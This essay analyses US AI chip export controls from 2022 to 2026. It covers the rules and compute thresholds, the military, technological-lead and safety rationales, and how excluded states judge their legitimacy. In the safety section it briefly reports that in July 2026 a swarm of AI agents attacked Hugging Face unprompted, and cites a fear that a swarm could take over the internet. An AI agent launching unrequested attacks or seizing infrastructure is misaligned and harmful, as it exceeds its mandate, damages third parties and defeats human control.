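# US AI chip controls: competition and safety as reasons, and how excluded states judge them

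## The chip controls since 2022 and what legitimacy means

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence before sending the most advanced AI chips to China. Over four years the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules, has extended them to more of the machines and memory used to make the chips, to more than forty other countries, and to the renting of hardware from abroad. The term "chip controls" covers all of these rules. They ration compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems.

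American officials defend the controls mainly as a way to keep AI out of a rival's armed forces and keep the United States ahead. Many other people support the same controls because they fear a catastrophe from advanced AI. Governments that need a licence to buy the chips have to decide which of these reasons they believe. Their judgement also matters for any plan to limit dangerous AI by limiting compute, because such a plan would have to work through the same chips and the same few suppliers.

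### Why a few states can refuse the rest

Making an advanced AI chip takes many steps, and at most of them there are only two or three firms to choose from. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from a Washington research institute, names the main firms. Nvidia and AMD, both American, lead in design, and designers depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing. It prints the circuits with machines from ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the most advanced kind, and also relies on tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The chip then needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it running. In 2023, SK Hynix had 53 percent of the market for this memory, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent.

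Newcomers struggle to enter chipmaking because a leading-edge plant costs upward of ten billion dollars and much of the skill comes only from years of production. So a supplier state, meaning one whose firms make the chips or the equipment, can refuse a buyer that has no comparable alternative.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore needs American permission to be shipped to certain buyers, even if it never enters the United States.

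A licence requirement makes exporters apply for permission rather than banning sales outright. The bureau either starts from a presumption that it will refuse or weighs each application case by case, so the same rule can close a market or leave it partly open, depending on how officials handle the applications. Refusing a licence also has less effect as buyers find substitutes. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market this year.

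### From the first rule to the H200 licences

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips (600 gigabytes a second). They also restricted chip-design software, chip-making equipment and its components, to make it harder for China to build such chips itself. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links, which it could legally sell to China.

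On 17 October 2023 the bureau closed that route. It dropped the test of link speed and tightened the test of computing speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP). According to CSIS, the threshold fell from 4,800 to 1,600. The lower threshold works together with a new test of performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area), so it covers small chips with high computing power, while a large, slower chip can still pass. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The Netherlands agreed that year to restrict exports of some of ASML's older but still capable machines.

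The December 2024 rules placed high-bandwidth memory under control, from the HBM2E generation onward, and extended American authority over chip-making equipment built abroad. The bureau also added about 140 companies to its Entity List, a register of firms that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the package included two new foreign direct product rules.

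The Biden administration published the most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country's tier. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other states would have faced limits on quantity, and states under an American arms embargo would have remained shut out. The rule would also have controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

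US policy on two Nvidia chips changed direction more than once. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits, but the administration stopped its export to China in April 2025. It reversed that decision in July, and in August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025, Trump agreed to the sale of the H200 to China under individual licences. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and well above every limit set since 2022, though it is not from Nvidia's newest generation. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. They show approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though approved chips were not necessarily delivered. Beijing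 at first resisted the H200, but later let a small number of Chinese companies buy it in capped quantities.

### The rule of November 2026

All these measures governed where chips went. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chips after 2022, could still rent time on thousands of them in Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power.

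The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, which binds at once while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with the rule's writing and direction, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own rule. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, takes this attribution as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. ("Super Intelligence" has been the American government's official term for AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

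Its main new feature is a worldwide end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. According to the National Law Review (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere, that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 states under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

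Suppose an operator in Norway orders Nvidia servers and plans to rent 1,000 H100 chips to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company. Nvidia now needs a licence, because the parent is in China and 1,000 such chips exceed the threshold. Putting half of the chips in Sweden doesn't remove the requirement if the two sites share their work, since the rule counts linked data centres as one. The requirement also applies if the operator rents to a Swiss firm that trains models for the Chinese company. If the operator buys the chips for Norwegian hospitals and later turns them over to the Chinese tenant, the operator itself must apply for the licence. Nvidia must also obtain records of the operator's checks on its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the operator refuses to supply them, the bureau will presume that Nvidia knew about the Chinese tenant.

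The bureau reviews these applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, if someone files a report. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

The rule also applies to past deployments, where its legal basis is less certain. Since 2023 the controls have covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Most of the industry took this to mean chips that such a company would receive. The bureau now says the phrase always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, and it advises firms that interpreted the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. But WilmerHale points out that the bureau had earlier told cloud companies that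 providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it that authority. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's account of past deployments "contestable".

The rule also addresses diversion, in which chips sold lawfully are passed on to users who may not have them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. A company with an American headquarters or parent can receive chips in any of the five without this licence if the exporter reports monthly what it shipped and to whom. When deciding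 on licences for other recipients, the bureau will consider, among other things, how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American system. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the rule's own summary names only the five countries.

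The remaining changes are narrower. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that certain designs are for data centres, and the bureau has removed some of the ways they could rebut that presumption. The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and control on model weights, but keeps worldwide authority over foreign-made advanced chips.

These terms had not changed by early December. On 26 November, Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia had paused orders in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. One source described the pause as a stopgap until the administration explained how to obtain licences. On 3 December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule as originally issued, though it could still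 change as a result of the comment period.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

TPP combines how many operations a chip can perform in a second with how large the numbers are that it works on. The bureau's formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. The factor of two is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

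Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a figure that already counts multiplication and addition separately. So the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the length halves, which gives the same answer. The threshold divided by this figure is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The small gap comes from rounding a chip's TPP to 16,000. Both chips give the same count because the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. TPP doesn't include memory, which is one reason the bureau controls high-bandwidth memory separately.

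About 760 chips fill some 95 standard servers. That is a large installation for a university but a small one for a leading AI company. xAI's Colossus data centre, for example, opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. The threshold therefore applies to projects far smaller than the largest training runs. It also measures capacity rather than use, so a company exceeds it by renting 800 chips for a week but not by renting 700 all year.

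The licences for direct sales to China are far larger. If all of the nearly 900,000 approved chips were H200s, they would total about 14 billion TPP, or nearly 1,200 times the threshold. The true total depends on the mix of chips, which the published count omits, but the comparison shows that the effect of the controls depends far more on licensing decisions than on the wording of the rules alone.

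### Three reasons for one set of rules

The military reason is the claim that controls keep chips from strengthening a rival's armed forces, weapons programmes and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limits on chips "critical for military advantage". The lead reason is the claim that controls should keep the United States as far ahead as possible in a foundational technology. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of this reason in September 2022, when he called for "as large a lead as possible". The safety reason is the claim that controls lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI through accident, loss of control or misuse.

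People who support the controls for military reasons, for safety, or to keep the largest possible lead can all support the same licence rule today, but they would disagree about when to lift it. Someone moved only by the military reason could in principle accept proof that the chips stay in civilian hands. That proof would not matter to someone who wants the largest possible lead, because a civilian industry also narrows the gap. Someone moved only by safety would ask what the user is doing with the compute and how carefully, and would have to ask American companies the same. Excluded states are those that are denied chips or need a special licence under rules they had no part in making. They often suspect that the controls serve a broader aim than any of these three, namely containment, a policy of limiting a rival's overall technological and economic rise, whatever it does with the technology.

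### Being justified and being believed

Whether a rule is justified is a separate question from whether the people subject to it believe it is. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane drew a similar distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which means making rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Perceived legitimacy, as applied to the chip controls, is legitimacy in the sociological sense. It is the belief of those subject to a rule that its maker has the right to make it and that the rule deserves compliance.

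Buchanan and Keohane had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, but when the United States governs conduct in another country, the question of its right to do so is hard to avoid. The imagined operator in Norway, for example, already owns the chips but must ask Washington before changing tenants. An American official could object that an export office rules nobody abroad and only sets terms for American goods, which a seller may decline to sell. The objection has some force for a chip that has not yet left the factory, but much less for the Norwegian operator.

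A control can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A control might reduce the chance of a catastrophe while the restricted state sees only an attempt to hold it back. A government might also accept a rule that does no good because the reasons given for it sounded right. Compliance does not prove that a state considers a rule legitimate. Malaysia may police its data centres because it thinks the American rule is fair or because it fears import restrictions, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The difference tends to appear when enforcement weakens, or when the supplier state asks for something it cannot compel, such as honest reports about what a country's own laboratories are doing.

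Four things seem most likely to shape that belief in the case of chips. One is what the people under the rule think it is for. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a gross and persistent gap between an institution's professed goals and its performance counts against its legitimacy, and when a government offers several reasons for one rule, critics can judge the rule against each of them. Another is whether the procedure is fair. Foreign companies can comment on the November rule, but it bound them before they could. Under the bureau's new reading of the 2023 text, some of them also broke the law while following the bureau's earlier advice.

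Equal application is a harder test for the controls to meet, because they depend on where a company has its headquarters. An American firm that builds a data centre in Malaysia can receive its chips without the new country licence, while a Malaysian firm building there cannot. The bureau can reply that the risk of diversion is lower with the American firm because it has far more power to inspect and punish that firm. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but it leaves the Malaysian firm at a disadvantage that it cannot remove by improving its own conduct.

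The last consideration is results, which for an excluded state include what it gets in return. Indonesia's government might accept losing some data centres if the rule made a catastrophe less likely for Indonesians too. A longer American lead would not by itself give Indonesia that benefit.

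## The case from military power and technological lead

In the first chip rule, issued in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the military uses of advanced computing and explained why it would also refuse chips to civilian buyers. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan had argued for the largest possible technological lead. Officials have used both arguments since, often together, although they would justify different rules.

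### What computing power does for an army

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It said China was also using them to design nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms, and to monitor its own citizens.

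The military need for computing power is clearest in nuclear weapons design. China last announced a nuclear test in 1996, so its designers have to calculate how a new warhead would behave. They divide a model of the warhead into small cells and calculate the pressure and temperature in each one, a tiny fraction of a second at a time. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows about sixteenfold. But these simulations need high-precision arithmetic, and AI chips are fastest at low precision, so the nuclear argument applies more to supercomputers than to the chips that companies buy to train AI.

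The bureau's evidence was also strongest for particular institutions. The rule tightened controls on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List, including four listed because of supercomputers that American officials linked to nuclear explosive work. Those listings alone would not justify refusing chips to a Chinese search engine or hospital, so the bureau relied on China's policy of military-civil fusion to justify the broader restrictions.

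### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian research and industry to the defence sector, so that each can use what the other develops. American law already restricted Americans' support for foreign missile or nuclear programmes, but generally only if they knew their work served one. The bureau argued that fusion makes this hard to know. An American engineer who services machines in a Shanghai chip plant, for example, may see only orders for phone processors while the plant also supplies a missile maker. The 2022 rule therefore required Americans to get a licence to help make the most advanced chips, even if they could not find out what the chips were for.

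Few chip technologies are purely military or purely commercial. The bureau gave the example of gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. They let a chip run 50 percent faster than older designs, and they resist radiation, so they suit military satellites as well as commercial products.

This is a good reason not to rely on a buyer's promise, but a weaker reason to refuse every buyer, because a national policy doesn't show that a particular company's chips reach a weapons laboratory. The bureau itself distinguished among users in China. It presumed it would refuse most applications, but it reviewed case by case those for chip-making equipment going to American or allied companies' factories there. A Chinese civilian company had no comparable way to show that it was harmless. If nobody can separate civilian from military users,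 hardly any proof it could offer would be enough.

### Sullivan's change of goal

Sullivan spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that works on technology and national security. According to the White House text, he said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

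A little arithmetic shows how much this changes. Suppose that each generation of chips is g times as fast as the one before, and that exporters may sell chips that are k generations old. The best American chip is then faster than the best exportable one by a factor of

g^k

and this gap stays the same for as long as the policy lasts, because the limit rises with the technology. If officials instead fix the limit at today's best chip, the gap after n generations is

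g^n

and it keeps growing. If speed doubles with each generation, a two-generation lag always means a factor of 4. A fixed limit also gives a factor of 4 after two generations, but 32 after five.

The 2022 rule set a fixed limit of 4,800 TPP. The H100 has 3.3 times as much. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's later B200 at 36,000 TPP, 7.5 times the limit, and its B300 at 54,000, 11 times the limit. The gap would have widened that far without any new US decision, and in 2023 the bureau also lowered the limit.

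Sullivan also described export controls as a way to hurt an adversary. He said the restrictions on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. This example shows that the military reason for controls can apply even when the US technological lead is not at risk. Such chips matter to anyone who wants to weaken the Russian army, though nobody expects Russia to overtake the United States by using them.

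### The argument for a lead

A government can list the military uses of today's AI, but probably not those of a model that nobody has built yet. The skills that make a model good at commercial programming or engineering could also help with cyberattacks and weapons design, and an army could quickly adopt them from civilian industry. If so, a rule against known military uses would come too late, and a general lead in AI would guard against the uses it missed. In a related argument written for Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) described a "de facto arms competition" and warned that a decisive Chinese lead in AI, together with gains in undersea warfare and space, could dramatically alter the balance of power.

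Restricting chips is the natural way to defend such a lead, because China has plenty of engineers, energy and state money but not enough good chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its well-known model of early 2025 on Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in other countries. These examples support the claim that China still depends on American designs, but they also show that Chinese companies could build leading models while the controls were in force, so the controls have at most slowed them.

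Keeping America's technological lead can also be a reason to sell chips. If foreign data centres run on American chips, their customers come to depend on American companies, and profits from the sales help pay for the next generation of chips. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, describes "compute containment" as a restrictive approach to American leadership and recommends "AI diplomacy".

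The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, announced in January 2025, tried both to restrict American chips and to spread them. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". The rule set no limits for 18 close allies and partners, a group that did not include Poland, a NATO ally. In any other country, buyers without special status could together have bought only the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. A government could have doubled that cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's.

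The risk of diversion could explain a cap on chip exports to Poland. But the White House also wanted to keep "frontier training at home", so it limited the share of their computing power that even the most trusted companies could place in any one foreign country. The White House could argue that the most valuable models are easier to guard at home, but the policy would also have kept other countries from hosting the most advanced work.

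### How the stated dangers changed

The government's account of the danger changed between 2022 and 2026, as did the way it spoke of leadership.

| Source | Uses it wanted to prevent | What it said about leadership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, rule of October 2022 | Faster military decisions, design of nuclear weapons and missiles, surveillance | China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
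| White House, fact sheet of January 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance | American technology should support AI use worldwide |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, rule of November 2026, with its press release | Weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, theft of algorithms, disinformation | The United States is the "global leader" and wants other countries to adopt its technology |

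In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worried mostly about how soldiers, weapons designers and police could use computers. By January 2025 it also saw AI models themselves as a danger, because they might help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) gives the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights as 10^26 training operations. 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would take about a month to perform that many.

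Of the chip controls, this rule came closest to serving the safety reason, at least the part that concerns misuse. The amount of computation used to train a model roughly indicates how capable it is, and so what someone could do with it. But the rule covered only models whose developers kept the weights private, so a developer could still have published equally capable weights for anyone to download. Whether an exporter could expect a licence also depended on the destination.

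When the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it kept linking AI training to weapons. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to look for warning signs when they supplied data centres that trained AI models for Chinese companies. The bureau said the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which treats denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security.

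Sullivan's speech and the January 2025 fact sheet don't mention accidents or loss of control, and neither do the reasons the bureau gave at the start of its 2022 and 2026 rules. Officials did know of these risks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models that could pose serious risks, including models that might evade human control, and the Action Plan recommended research on controlling AI systems. But those measures concerned how Americans develop AI, not who may buy chips.

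A foreign government reading the bureau's reasons for the controls will find a case against hostile users, but no suggestion that a well-meaning American laboratory could also cause a catastrophe. The law may partly explain this omission. Congress authorised the bureau to control exports for national security and foreign policy, so officials have good reason to write in those terms, whatever else they worry about.

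The design of the November rule is some evidence that the military reason matters most. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Such systems are central to the business of companies like ByteDance, so an official who cared only about the size of the technological lead would have had little reason to exempt them.

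Other features of the rule fit the military rationale less well. A Chinese company's supplier needs a licence whether the project is large-scale drug discovery or missile design, although officials may decide the applications differently. The National Law Review notes that the rule also doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents inside the United States. A missile designer could use chips in Texas just as well as chips in Malaysia. The bureau could reply that export law covers only exports, and that American authorities can investigate a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Malaysia.

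### Whether a lead can be large enough

A government that wants the largest possible lead can never say it has achieved its goal, because even if China is five years behind, a six-year lead would be better.

Supporters have two good replies. First, every restriction reduces American companies' sales and strains relations with allies, so a sensible government stops when the harm exceeds the benefit. Sullivan himself confined the goal to certain foundational technologies. Second, the goal suits a period in which nobody knows how much of a lead would be decisive. Officials who set the target too low might discover the mistake only after China had caught up, but they can relax the rules later if the target proves too high.

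These replies show that the controls would have a limit, but the limit depends on American costs and estimates. The replies include no condition that China could meet to have the controls lifted. Under an arms control treaty, by contrast, a state that gives up a weapon or admits inspectors usually receives something in return.

In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security made one promise about the future of its unilateral control, which was to replace it if a relevant multilateral export control regime adopted one. The obvious candidate was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on exports of arms and technology with military uses. Agreement was unlikely because the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Even if the members had agreed, the change would have given more governments a say in the control without setting a condition for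 ending it.

### The small yard and its growth

In April 2023 Sullivan described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning that the United States would strictly guard a few technologies and leave the rest of its trade with China alone. Six months later the bureau extended the controls to less capable chips and more countries. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the bureau also restricted equipment for certain chips below 16 nanometres, an older and much larger class than the most advanced chips, and added 13 companies to the Entity List.

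The controls continued to expand. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair the growth of its own semiconductor industry. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American regulations. Some companies from friendly countries now face limits too. Another law firm, Holland & Knight, reports that under the November 2026 rule, chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", and those without existing approval face immediate disruption.

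The bureau says it has had to close loopholes to keep the controls effective, and several of the changes support this. Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the 2022 limits, and Chinese companies rented access abroad to chips they could not buy, so a rule that ignored both would have achieved little. On this account, the bureau closed gaps in the controls without widening their scope.

That defence works for rented computing power, but less well for the effort to hold back China's own chip industry, which would exist even if nobody evaded American rules. But that effort was not new in 2024, since the bureau had already written in the 2022 rule that China's ability to make such chips at home would be contrary to American interests. The yard was larger from the start than Sullivan's phrase suggested, because so much of a modern economy depends on advanced chips. It has also shrunk at times,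 as when the government abandoned the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement.

### Chip sales for a share of the proceeds

Giving the American government a share of a chip's price does not change what a weapons designer can do with the chip. Critics therefore see the H20 and H200 sales as evidence that officials will trade security for money.

The H20 arrangement was never very formal. After President Trump announced the 15 percent payment, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a rule implementing it.

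For the H200, the payment takes the form of a tariff. The chips come from Taiwan and, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), go to the United States for independent testing and incur a 25 percent tariff before they continue to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money on import. The bureau has reviewed applications case by case since January 2026. Exporters must not reduce supply to American customers, and they can send China and Macau at most half as many chips as they ship to US customers for domestic use. Chinese buyers must follow compliance and screening procedures.

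Only the buyer checks, and perhaps the testing, have much to do with military use. The limit of one half protects the American lead by keeping China's purchases of these chips well below America's. It could still allow hundreds of thousands of chips into China, many more than a weapons laboratory is likely to need.

Supporters and opponents of the change both claimed to be protecting the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, defended it by saying that controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that shutting American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the opposing view in Washington, that the United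 States should deny Chinese laboratories computing power to preserve its lead.

Kessler's defence also comes close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. Under the new policy, China could buy a powerful but older chip while American companies moved on to newer ones. The B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of the H200, according to the National Law Review's figures. A supporter of the policy could reasonably say that this lead is large enough and American companies should earn money from the rest of the market.

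The sales are harder to reconcile with the argument from military-civil fusion. The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. To justify this on military grounds, officials had to believe either that they could distinguish these companies' uses from military ones or that leakage to the military would do little harm. Either belief weakens the 2022 case for refusing nearly everyone.

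The sales have since stopped. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported on 18 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s and similar licensed chips to China and had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter ending 25 October. It did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent. Reuters, cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Chinese import policy may therefore have limited these sales more than American licensing did.

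Even if the tariff had applied to the full value of that quarter's sales, it would have raised only $600 million, which is very little for the American government, so money is unlikely to have been the main motive. There is better evidence that officials trade the controls for diplomatic or domestic political gains. Trump announced the H200 decision after meeting President Xi Jinping. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, claimed that the controversy over Huang, who had resigned the week before, explained the timing of the November 2026 rule. Doshi served the rival party and was offering an interpretation, so his claim carries limited weight.

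The clearest case is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. It extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to any firm in which they owned at least half, so that they could no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through such a subsidiary. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule in November 2025, after trade negotiations with China. In return, Beijing suspended some of its new limits on exports of rare earths, which American arms makers need. Officials could defend the bargain as a gain for security because they gave up one protection to obtain another. But they also showed Beijing that it could win relief from an American security rule by restricting something the United States needed, without changing how its armed forces used chips.

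## The case from AI safety

Many of the people who most fear that developers will lose control of advanced AI also support the chip controls. The best known is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had backed chip controls and transparency laws to "preserve optionality", or keep choices open, until the dangers were clearer.

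Safety advocates support chip controls for several reasons. Some think a lead over China would give American developers time to slow down. Some expect a small group of developers to agree on limits more easily than a large one. Others want to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, or see control of chips as a bargaining tool. Many advocates hold more than one of these views, although the views can lead to different policies once the controls are in place.

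### Time to slow down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argued that democracies could slow autocracies down by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, and use the time gained to build powerful AI more carefully. Quartz quotes him as saying "We should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. The argument relies on the fact that the most capable models need the most compute. If Chinese companies cannot make or buy enough of it, they fall behind, and an American developer can then spend months testing a model before release without being overtaken.

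In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes the risk of disaster would fall greatly if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" and they used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers had little to study. Today's models can do both. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of more AI, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

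Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had worked out the mathematics of a similar race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and it then avoids disaster with probability s. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's skill exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader spends more than Δ on safety, the runner-up can overtake it by spending less, but it also makes a disaster more likely. Whether it takes that risk depends on its enmity, e, which is 0 if it doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it thinks the leader's success would be as bad as a disaster. The most safety the leader can choose without provoking the runner-up is

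s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Between complete enemies, a lead of 0.2 pays for a safety level of only 0.2, so four races in five end in disaster. If enmity falls by half, the same lead pays for 0.4. The model supports Amodei's claim that a larger lead leaves more room for caution, though it also shows that better relations would have the same effect.

The leader in the model always uses its lead to slow down and work on safety, but real leaders may not. Both the time argument and the competition argument are reasons to keep China behind. But under the time argument, a lead makes nobody safer until the leader gives up some of it for safety work, and a government that follows Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead has no reason to do that.

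Amodei has defended the controls on grounds of both competition and safety. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he defended them after DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. He wrote that cheaper training doesn't make chips less important, because companies put the savings into training better models. He argued that making AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them. If China got them, it would share a "bipolar" world with the United States and might turn its talent and industry to military uses; otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. Amodei said he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. He did not say that the United States should use its lead to slow down.

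In that essay he also suggested that the American lead might last, because AI systems would help build smarter ones. By September 2026 he was citing the same process as a reason to slow down. A country that slows this process gives up part of what was supposed to make its lead permanent. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026), Amodei still urged democracies in the September essay to keep a lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) adds that he would not accept a slowdown that let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

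A country can consistently seek the largest possible lead and then use part of it for caution. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes closest to setting out such a plan. The company thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Without that lead, it warns, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei made a similar argument to the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025, saying that nothing would stop either country from pushing ahead if they were about even. But Anthropic also describes the competition as a contest with no finish line, which makes it hard to know when the leader could safely slow down.

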